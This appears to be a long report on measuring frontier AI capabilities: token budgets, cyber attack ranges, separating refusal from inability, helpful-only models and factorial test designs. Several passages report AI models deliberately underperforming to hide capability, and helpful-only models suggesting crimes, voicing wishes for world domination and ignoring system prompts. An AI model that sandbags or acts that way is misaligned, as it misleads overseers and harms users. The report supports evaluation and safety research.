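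McFadyen and colleagues also compared using the full token budget on one long attempt with splitting it across ten separate attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. The gains were smaller on Terminal-Bench (6.3 points) and on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro (2.8 points each).

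The first two benchmarks ask questions that an agent can answer without tools, so even a short attempt can produce a full answer. Splitting the budget into separate attempts began to help at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, where each agent has to explore the program before it can repair anything. Newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

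The HealthBench figure is probably too high. The model that graded the answers made large errors in both directions, and the figure counts the best of ten attempts, so upward errors raise it while most downward errors have no effect. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, but that would be true of an average, not a best-of-ten score. On Humanity's Last Exam the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so grading errors can't explain the gain there.

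### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model's curve can be higher for several reasons. McFadyen and colleagues separate *reach* (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts), *reliability* (how often it succeeds on those tasks) and *efficiency* (how many output tokens a success takes).

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest to the newest model, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 percentage points on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on Terminal-Bench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The rise was largest on FrontierMath, at 63 points, but that benchmark has only 12 tasks, and some of the newer models may have seen the public problems in training.

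Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per success as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks, and about four fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro. There was no clear change in efficiency on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the progress at large budgets thus came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently.

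A small budget hides some of this progress, because the hardest tasks usually need the most tokens. An evaluator who uses the same small budget for every generation could conclude that a new model is only slightly better than the last. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, but the averages don't show these losses.

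### Cyber tasks

The evidence for very large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the AI security company Irregular, describes tests with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. Older models' performance tended to level off early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. Models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

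The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

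AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that METR's results suggested a weaker effect on software tasks. For instance, Opus 4.5's time horizon had barely changed when METR gave it a larger budget in Claude Code.

Longer attacks showed the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two AISI *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent attacks in many linked steps. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the other range, an attack on an industrial control system, has seven. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would bring it to between 15 and 16. An attacker can get this improvement without technical skill by paying for more tokens.

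In the June study, three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it could get no further, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so near the top. According to AISI, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that all of these models failed to complete it.

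### How the budget changes a time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates 80% time horizons on its shorter cyber tasks with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI chose this small budget knowing that it understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the best models succeeded on so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview always solved the six longest tasks. In February, AISI had estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

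The July post used a statistical method that accounts for attempts cut off by the budget. At the frontier, the estimated 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one slightly older model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In both cases the larger budget multiplied the horizon by six or seven. That is more than two doublings, or about a year of progress at the February rate.

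The evidence for the 14-hour figure is much weaker than the evidence that the horizon grows with the budget. In May, the longest task in the suite was one that takes an expert 12 hours, so the estimate extends beyond anything AISI tested unless it has since added longer tasks. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

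The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. A time horizon therefore means little unless the budget is also given, and comparing two models is fair only if both had the same budget. A fixed token budget also becomes less realistic over time, because the same money buys more tokens as prices fall.

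### How many tokens a long task needs

Before testing on longer tasks, an evaluator would like to know how large the budget should be. AISI looked at 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks and plotted the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed against the time a skilled person would take. The points roughly follow a power law,

*T* = *a* × *h*^*β*,

where *T* is the number of tokens, *h* is the human time, *a* is a constant and the exponent *β* is about 0.7 to 1.0. If *β* is 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If it is 0.7, the longer task needs about 1.6 times as many.

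AISI illustrates this with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. With an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, an hour-long task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a 40-hour working week should need 13 to 40 times as many as an hour. In AISI's examples, each step is a 1,000-fold increase. Taken literally, that gives much higher exponents, about 1.7 for the first step and 1.9 for the second. Counting a week as 168 hours lowers the second to about 1.35, which is still above 1.0.

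Rounding could explain the first step, since 20,000 and 1.2 million tokens are only a factor of 60 apart, but it can't easily explain the second. If an hour-long task needs 5 million tokens, the power law gives 66 to 200 million for a working week. Reaching a billion with an exponent of 1 would require 25 million tokens for an hour-long task and more than 400,000 for a one-minute task.

The examples may describe ordinary runs rather than the successes with the lowest token use, which the fitted line describes. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that AISI says would take an engineer weeks. The fitted exponent may also be too low, because a task that needs more tokens than the cap can't be recorded as a success. The long tasks in the data are therefore the ones that agents happened to solve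 with relatively few tokens.

To plan a budget, an evaluator could measure the tokens used on successful hour-long tasks and multiply by the number of hours a longer task takes a human. This assumes that token use grows in proportion to human time (an exponent of 1). If an hour-long task takes 3 million tokens, a 20-hour task should get at least 60 million. If many attempts then run out of tokens while still making progress, the budget is too small.

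### When extra tokens stop helping

An agent may keep working long after its chance of success has stopped rising. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that had to improve other AI models by training them further. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On a much harder set, about 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer, which could easily be chance. The agents kept refining the strategy they had started with, although they needed a different one.

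*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to tell when starting a new attempt would use tokens better than continuing the current one. It measures four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens by Elo rating, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one batch has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that it contains the best attempt, so making ten times as many attempts gains exactly 400 points. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they learned from their own earlier work. By the largest budgets, every one of them gained less than that on average across the benchmarks. They were still improving, but starting again and keeping the best result would have gained more per token, provided there was a way to identify the best result.

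Long attempts fail more often. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites findings that failed attempts cost more than successful ones and that accuracy is highest at intermediate cost. But hard tasks lead to both long attempts and failures, so these findings don't show that a smaller budget would have improved results.

### Cost and stopping rules

One attempt at a cyber task costs little. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 for one model. Irregular paid under $1 per run on its easier tasks and close to $100 per run on a few of the hardest.

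Irregular proposes choosing the budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to agents that are stuck. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest.

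That budget gives the most successes per dollar, but it can be too small for a safety test. Suppose 100 attempts with 10 million tokens each cost $300 and produce 40 successes, or $7.50 per success. With 50 million tokens each, they cost $800 and produce 48, or about $17 per success. A tester following the rule would choose the smaller budget and miss the eight additional successes, which may show whether the model is dangerous. An attacker with a valuable target would willingly pay $17 per success. Cost per success is more useful for estimating whether an attack would be worth paying for than for finding the limit of what a model can do.

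Epoch AI's tests on open mathematics problems show how much a fixed limit can matter. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests whether agents can prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures, posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in the proof checker Lean. Five models had one attempt each per conjecture, with each attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000.

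Later attempts with Astra used larger budgets and various changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, of which less than $5,000 went on the successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that these later attempts were not systematic and that the official score is still 3%.

The benefit of a larger budget varied widely between problems. Astra solved the two original conjectures in every attempt, six at one and four at the other. The six successes on the first cost between $47 and $271. If each attempt had stopped at $100, only two would have succeeded, and the cost per success would have been about $266. With a $300 limit, the cost per success was $159. The three additional conjectures each cost between $363 and $1,384 per success, and Astra failed at least once on each. A single attempt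 at each with a $300 limit would have solved none of them. Astra completed 172 attempts at another 56 conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none.

These results can't separate the effect of longer attempts from that of more attempts or a changed agent. The first run does allow one direct comparison, because its budget was accidentally larger than intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered the run at an older model's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts that reached the limit had actually spent $545 to $572. In that run Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, which they excluded from the official score. Nearly doubling the budget thus raised the number of solutions from two to three. The comparison is imperfect because the agent could see its remaining budget. When it had actually spent $300, its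 display showed only about $160 spent, and it might have worked differently if the display had been correct.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Those proofs show that AI can solve a problem a few weeks after a $300 attempt and several more expensive ones have failed. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, so the proofs don't show what Astra could have done with more money.

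AISI is working on a way to find *minimum informative budgets* by checking whether what a model can do has stopped improving with more compute. Until such a method exists, an evaluator could start with a generous cap on the development tasks and look at why each failed attempt ended. Attempts that ran out of tokens while still making progress should continue with twice the budget. Attempts that ended in repetition should start again, perhaps with a different prompt. The evaluator can stop when another doubling solves no new tasks, or when the budget exceeds what the attacker or user described in the claim could afford. If the evaluator runs out of money first, the result applies only up to the budget tested. Predicting the rest of the curve from cheaper runs would save a lot of money, but AISI lists that as an open question.

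## Telling refusal apart from inability

A larger budget doesn't help if the agent refuses to do the work. Suppose the agent in the accounting repair won't run the old attack to show that the vulnerability is fixed. An evaluator who counts this refusal as an ordinary failure will conclude that the model can't do security work, even though someone with a less restricted version might be able to complete the whole task.

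### What can stop an agent that has the skill

An outright refusal is easy to spot because the trajectory is short. The model declines the task in its first reply, and the loop ends with almost all of the budget unused.

An agent can also refuse partway through a task. For example, it may find a security hole and repair it, but then decline to run the old attack, writing that it can't help with exploiting software. It may have completed hundreds of useful steps by then. A scoring program that only runs a final check will give it the same zero as an agent that never found the hole, so the evaluator should note the step at which the agent declined and give credit for the steps before it.

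In a weakened attempt, the agent never openly declines. It might send the program a harmless request instead of the attack, see nothing happen and report that the vulnerability is fixed. This looks like careless work, and often it is. But if the same model does better on a task that needs similar steps and is unrelated to attacks, such as reproducing an ordinary crash, it may be holding back. The model may also mention a worry about harm in its written reasoning. In some weakened attempts, the model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do.

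Anthropic looked for such attempts when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card (the developer's report on a new model), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. A model can read far more transcripts than people can, but it may miss a plausible-looking stand-in for an attack, so someone should still check a sample by hand.

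When a safeguard classifier blocks a prompt, the evidence appears outside the model's own text. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering before it reached the model. When a classifier blocked a prompt, testers using the API got a refusal and no answer. In Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. An evaluator who read only the answers would have attributed them to Fable 5, but the scaffold recorded the switch in a separate log entry.

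### Scoring attempts that stopped early

METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count an attempt that ended in an ethical refusal as a success. This is risky because the step the model declines is often the hardest. If the developer can supply a helpful-only version of the model, rerunning the task with it gives much better evidence.

Even without a rerun, the evaluator can work out a range for what the agent would have scored if it hadn't refused. Suppose refusals or blocks stop the agent on a share *ρ* of the tasks, and it succeeds on a share *a* of the others. Its plain score is (1 − *ρ*)*a*. Its success rate without refusals would be the same if it would have failed every task it didn't attempt, and (1 − *ρ*)*a* + *ρ* if it would have solved them all. For example, if the agent refuses 28 of the 70 held-out tasks and solves 21 of the other 42, its plain score is 30%, and without refusals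 it would have scored between 30% and 70%, leaving aside random variation between attempts.

The agent's 50% score on the tasks it attempted describes the whole set only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks from AI, had this problem with a molecular biology test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions, but on those it answered, it scored higher than a pre-release OpenAI model, which refused none and scored 56.2%. Opus 4 may have known more biology or answered easier questions. Comparing the two models on only the questions that Opus 4 answered would help show which.

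*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a new form of training improved a model's behaviour, and checks whether the improvement came only from refusing more. Another model sorted the answers into refusals, partial refusals and full answers. On the questions that neither the trained model nor the baseline had refused, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. An evaluator could compare a helpful-only model with the released one in the same way.

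The rule for scoring blocked questions can change a result substantially. The benchmarking company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked, the score was 93.18%, the second highest on the leaderboard. When Vals AI counted each block as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which put the model in 94th place.

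If both scores come from the same run, they also give a rough estimate of Fable 5's accuracy on the questions that weren't blocked. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the 37.6-point difference, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly on its own. Its accuracy on the unblocked questions was therefore at least 89%, and the blocks caused almost all of its fall to 94th place. Vals AI's overall index, which covers many subjects, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the blocks were hardly noticeable in the average.

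On the long tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the classifiers triggered on about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. Those tasks were probably no harder, because GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and 24.0% of the whole set. The drop seems to come from the switch to Opus 4.8. To measure Fable 5's skill, an evaluator should use only the tasks it completed alone. Results on the whole set measure the product that customers receive.

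### How small refusal rates add up

A long task gives an agent many occasions to refuse. Call a step a *decision point* if the model might decline there, for example when it reads about the attack, writes code for it or runs that code. If the model refuses with probability *r* at each of *n* decision points, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through all of them is

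(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 2% chance of refusing at each of 100 decision points, it passes all of them without refusing 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time. At 0.2%, it does so 82% of the time. Someone asking a chatbot single questions would hardly notice a 2% refusal rate, but that rate is enough to stop most long tasks of this kind.

Suppose the agent would complete 60% of these tasks if it never refused. At a refusal rate of 2% it completes about 8%, and at 0.2% about 49%. Its score rises sixfold without any change in skill. (The calculation assumes that refusals are as common in attempts that would have succeeded as in attempts that would have failed.)

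Refusals also lower scores most on the longest tasks. At the same 2% rate, the agent gets through a task with only 10 decision points 82% of the time. If the evaluator plots success against task length, the steep fall can be mistaken for a model losing track of its work, and the evaluator will underestimate the time horizon.

Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, though, because a model may refuse only on particular tasks. Suppose it refuses at 20% of the decision points in one task out of ten and never refuses in the other nine. The average rate is still 2%, but the agent gets through about 90% of the tasks without refusing, compared with 13% under independence. Refusals could also become more likely as signs of harm accumulate, in which case a rate measured on early steps would be too low for later ones.

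For these reasons, the evaluator should count how many whole trajectories end in refusal rather than extrapolate from single prompts. A single-prompt test would also have to be very large. If a model refuses none of 300 prompts, the evaluator can only rule out refusal rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, the agent would get through 100 independent decision points without refusing only 37% of the time.

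### Helpful-only models

The most direct way to separate refusal from inability is to run the same test on the released model and on a helpful-only version. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, and the released version refused. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model had the ability. Both refusal and inability therefore prevent the released model from running such a campaign, but if a more skilled successor had the ability, only refusal would prevent it.

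A helpful-only result shows what people could do with the model if the refusals were gone, for instance if someone stole the weights and removed them, but not what a customer can get from the released model. The evaluator also has to check that the helpful-only version complies. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, found that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. A low score from such a model could therefore reflect either refusal or inability, as it could with the released model.

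Some evidence suggests that refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on cultural knowledge after successive stages of training. Refusals rose from stage to stage, but accuracy on the sensitive questions that the models still answered did not fall. The paper interprets this to mean that training blocks the expression of knowledge without erasing it. However, accuracy may have held up only because the models kept answering the questions they knew best. The result also may not carry over to long agent tasks, which take much more work than answering a question about culture.

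### Tests with the classifiers off

Turning off a classifier leaves the weights unchanged, so it gives a cleaner comparison than a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with the same weights. Fable 5, the public product, has additional classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. In cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 handled the task whenever the classifiers detected cyber work.

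Safeguards can also hide progress from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but only comparable with them. Someone who could test only the public version might have concluded that the new model was no better at cyber tasks.

AISI turned off the cyber classifiers when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that testing with lowered safeguards is meant to measure underlying capability and doesn't reflect how its models ordinarily behave in public use. But a model may still refuse when no classifier is running.

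How often it does so can be seen in figures that OpenAI published in August 2026, when it expanded Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often various models responded to requests for advanced security work, such as combining several weaknesses into one attack:

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
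|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the system-level safeguards changed the result by only half a percentage point. Sol's own refusals therefore account for nearly all of the gap on these requests, and a test with the classifiers off would have shown very little about its skill.

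The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the jump to 95% as a change in compliance more than in intelligence. That seems right, but the article goes too far in calling GPT-5.6-Cyber the same underlying model, because OpenAI built it by training Sol further, both to refuse less and to do better at specialised tasks. The percentages measure only whether a model responds, not whether its answer works, and they come from OpenAI's own unpublished set of requests.

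OpenAI's results on actual tasks were much closer. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known weaknesses into working attacks. On a harder benchmark, ExploitBench, Sol did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. Sol also scored higher at finding weaknesses and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model's shorter, less detailed reports.

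Sol declined 98% of OpenAI's advanced requests but beat the specialised model at building attacks in a benchmark. The wording and setting of a task evidently affect whether Sol refuses. An evaluator therefore can't apply a refusal rate measured on one set of prompts to another, or assume that a model that complies in a benchmark will comply with a similar request from a customer.

### Vetted access for defenders

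Security workers need many of the same skills as attackers, and refusals hinder their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models refuse many of these workers' requests at high rates. According to The Next Web, when the US government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

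Daybreak's first tier, Blue, offers Sol without the system-level safeguards, and its second, Red, offers the specialised cyber models. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal assurances. Since September 2026 it has also required users with individual accounts to use hardware security keys.

Tests at one of these tiers show what an approved customer can do with an existing product, which makes them more realistic than tests of an internal helpful-only model. They don't show what the general public can do, but they are relevant to some misuse, since an attacker could steal an approved account or work for an approved company. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks of misuse and misalignment. Results from the Red tier reflect both fewer refusals and further training, so they can't show how much difference fewer refusals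 alone made.

Few developers or institutes publish a full paired comparison, which would run both versions of a model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and budget, and report refusals, blocks and successes separately for each. Vals AI's two scores come close, but they cover short questions. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic chose which of its two products to evaluate according to the context. OpenAI gives completion rates for one set of requests and success rates for others. Nobody can calculate from these publications how many points an agent loses to refusals on long cybersecurity or biology tasks.

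### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

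"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models in two ways. The first aimed only to stop it from refusing. The second also aimed to make it as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity, with access to tools. Both changed the weights, so neither is elicitation in the strict sense.

The first condition brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA. But those benchmarks consist of questions, so the results don't rule out a small change in how well the model handles long tasks.

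Refusal hid ability most clearly on a test with long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model scored 0 because it refused. After the biology training, it scored above the experts, who got about 20%. The released model seldom refused on the three other internal biology tests, so better scores there must have come mainly from web browsing and the additional training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. Even with training data made for this task, the model remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

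Removing refusals did not improve cybersecurity results, because the original model had never refused on these tests. Further training raised its score on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early on a promising approach.

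Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. For cybersecurity, they used the released version, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. The biology-trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse on the other three, but scored about the same on average in SecureBio's external tests. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the gpt-oss weights.

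The study is less convincing as an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited, and they compared the trained gpt-oss with other open models without such training. AISI's later work on token budgets also suggests that short or poorly managed attempts can miss much of a model's cyber skill, though mostly in newer models. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only for models of that generation. OpenAI now rates GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in cybersecurity, so a worst-case study of a model at that level could reach a very different result.

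### What else changes when refusals go

A helpful-only model is a reliable measure of skill only if the extra training changes refusals and little else. The evidence on this is mixed. Researchers worry most about *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined five existing models that refuse few or no requests, three from Anthropic and two built on the open Qwen models. One of the Qwen-based models was often badly misaligned. It suggested crimes to users who asked harmless questions and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 showed milder and less frequent signs of misalignment, typically a stated wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help more. Most of the five also went along with users' delusions, and most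 complied with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse.

The study then trained its own models to stop refusing and saw many of the same problems. Models trained on the same amount of harmless data did not become broadly misaligned, so training in general was probably not the cause. Models that also learned a consistent character, with principles for when and why to comply, had fewer of these problems, though they still tended to flatter users.

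Other results are less worrying. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as advice to a vulnerable user. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that extreme misalignment stayed near zero after training against refusals, and that the training reduced capability only slightly. But every model in that study took harmful actions more often when working as an agent, so a model can seem well behaved in conversation and still act worse with tools.

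Little has been published about the models OpenAI calls "rail-free", which are similar to helpful-only models. Researchers have reported that some of these models wrote in their reasoning about ignoring human values, a sign of broader misalignment. OpenAI has not disclosed how it reduced the cyber refusals of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident can't show whether fewer refusals lead to such behaviour.

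These findings matter more for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. If a helpful-only model solves a task, it has the skill, even if its character has changed. But if it takes a harmful action nobody asked for, the released model might not have done so. A helpful-only model can also understate capability. When good results at arithmetic would have worked against a goal it had been given, the version of Claude Opus 4.5 without refusals deliberately did badly more often than the released version did.

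### Refusals as a barrier to misuse

Some people object that a score without refusals exaggerates the danger, because it describes a model that the public can't use. This is a reasonable objection when the claim is about ordinary users of a hosted product. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards with its own staff and outside testers, and concluded that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If few attackers can get past the safeguards, the model's abilities without them matter much less to the risk from the hosted product.

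Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time without safeguards, and 5% of attackers can get past the safeguards. If each attacker tries once, about 3% succeed. That figure is too low if the attackers who get past the safeguards are also the most skilled, or if one of them tells the others how to do it. The 5% is much harder to measure than the 60%, because testers can only try the methods they think of.

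The barrier may not exist for other attackers. Anyone with the weights of an open model can train away its refusals, as the gpt-oss study confirmed, and a thief with stolen weights could do the same to a closed one. An approved customer may have access to a version with fewer restrictions. The evaluator should use the score without refusals for claims about these people, and should include the refusals and classifiers in the test for claims about the public product.

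A score measured with safeguards on also goes out of date faster. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time without changing the model, and a looser setting could expose skills that the first test missed. If evaluators have already measured the model without safeguards, they only need to retest the safeguards after each adjustment.

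## Measuring the three methods together

Suppose the evaluator gives the accounting agent a better scaffold and its score hardly rises, because the model still refuses the security step. The evaluator then tries a version of the model with fewer refusals on the basic scaffold. That hardly helps either, because the agent now loses track of its work. Each method looks useless by itself, so the evaluator never learns that the two together would have finished the job.

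### The crossed design

An evaluator can find out how the methods work together by testing every combination, a design statisticians call *crossed* or factorial. If each method has two levels (basic or better scaffold, small or large token budget, usual or fewer refusals), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The tasks and the scoring stay the same in all eight.

With only two methods, let *S*₀ be the success rate with neither, *S*₁ and *S*₂ the rates with one of them alone, and *S*₁₂ the rate with both. If the gains add, then

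*S*₁₂ = *S*₁ + *S*₂ − *S*₀.

If they multiply, then

*S*₁₂ = *S*₁ × *S*₂ / *S*₀.

If one method replaces the other, *S*₁₂ is hardly higher than the better of *S*₁ and *S*₂. For example, if the agent succeeds 10% of the time with neither method and 20% with either one alone, both together should give 30% if the gains add, 40% if they multiply and 20% if the methods replace one another. The *interaction* is the actual result minus the additive prediction. In these three cases it is 0, +10 and −10 percentage points, respectively.

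*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. The evaluator should therefore compare the conditions task by task as well as by overall score.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent completes a task only if it never refuses, has a workable scaffold and finishes within its budget. In this invented example, the three chances are independent and start at 0.13, 0.2 and 0.3, so the agent succeeds 0.13 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.8% of the time. Cutting the refusal rate from 2% to 0.2% at each of 100 decision points raises the first chance to 0.82. A better scaffold raises the second to 0.6, and a larger budget raises the third to 0.6.

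| Refusals | Scaffold | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual | basic | small | 0.8% |
| fewer | basic | small | 4.9% |
| usual | better | small | 2.3% |
| usual | basic | large | 1.6% |
| fewer | better | small | 14.8% |
| fewer | basic | large | 9.8% |
| usual | better | large | 4.7% |
| fewer | better | large | 29.5% |

With all three changes, the success rate is about 30%, but an evaluator who tested each change separately and added the gains to the baseline would predict about 7%. The better scaffold triples the success rate with or without the other two changes, so the number of points it adds depends on what else limits the agent. It adds 1.6 points when it is the only change and 20 points when the other two are already in place.

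The success rate on real tasks is unlikely to match the product exactly. Removing refusals helps less if the model refuses the hardest tasks. For example, if the agent has half its usual chance of completing the tasks it used to refuse, it succeeds 17% of the time with all three improvements, instead of 30%. A method also adds little or nothing if its factor is already close to 1, as with removing refusals in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss.

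### What the full design costs

If the claim concerns only the strongest possible attacker, the evaluator can test only the last condition in the table. The other rows matter for attackers who have only some of the advantages. In the example, someone with plenty of money and a good scaffold, but no way around the public model's refusals, would succeed 4.7% of the time.

A cheaper version of the test has five conditions: the baseline, each method alone and all three together. This shows whether the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but not which pair of methods is responsible. The full design takes 2,800 attempts, with 5 per condition at each of the 70 held-out tasks. AISI paid about $10 for an average cyber attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, the four large-budget conditions alone would cost about $14,000.

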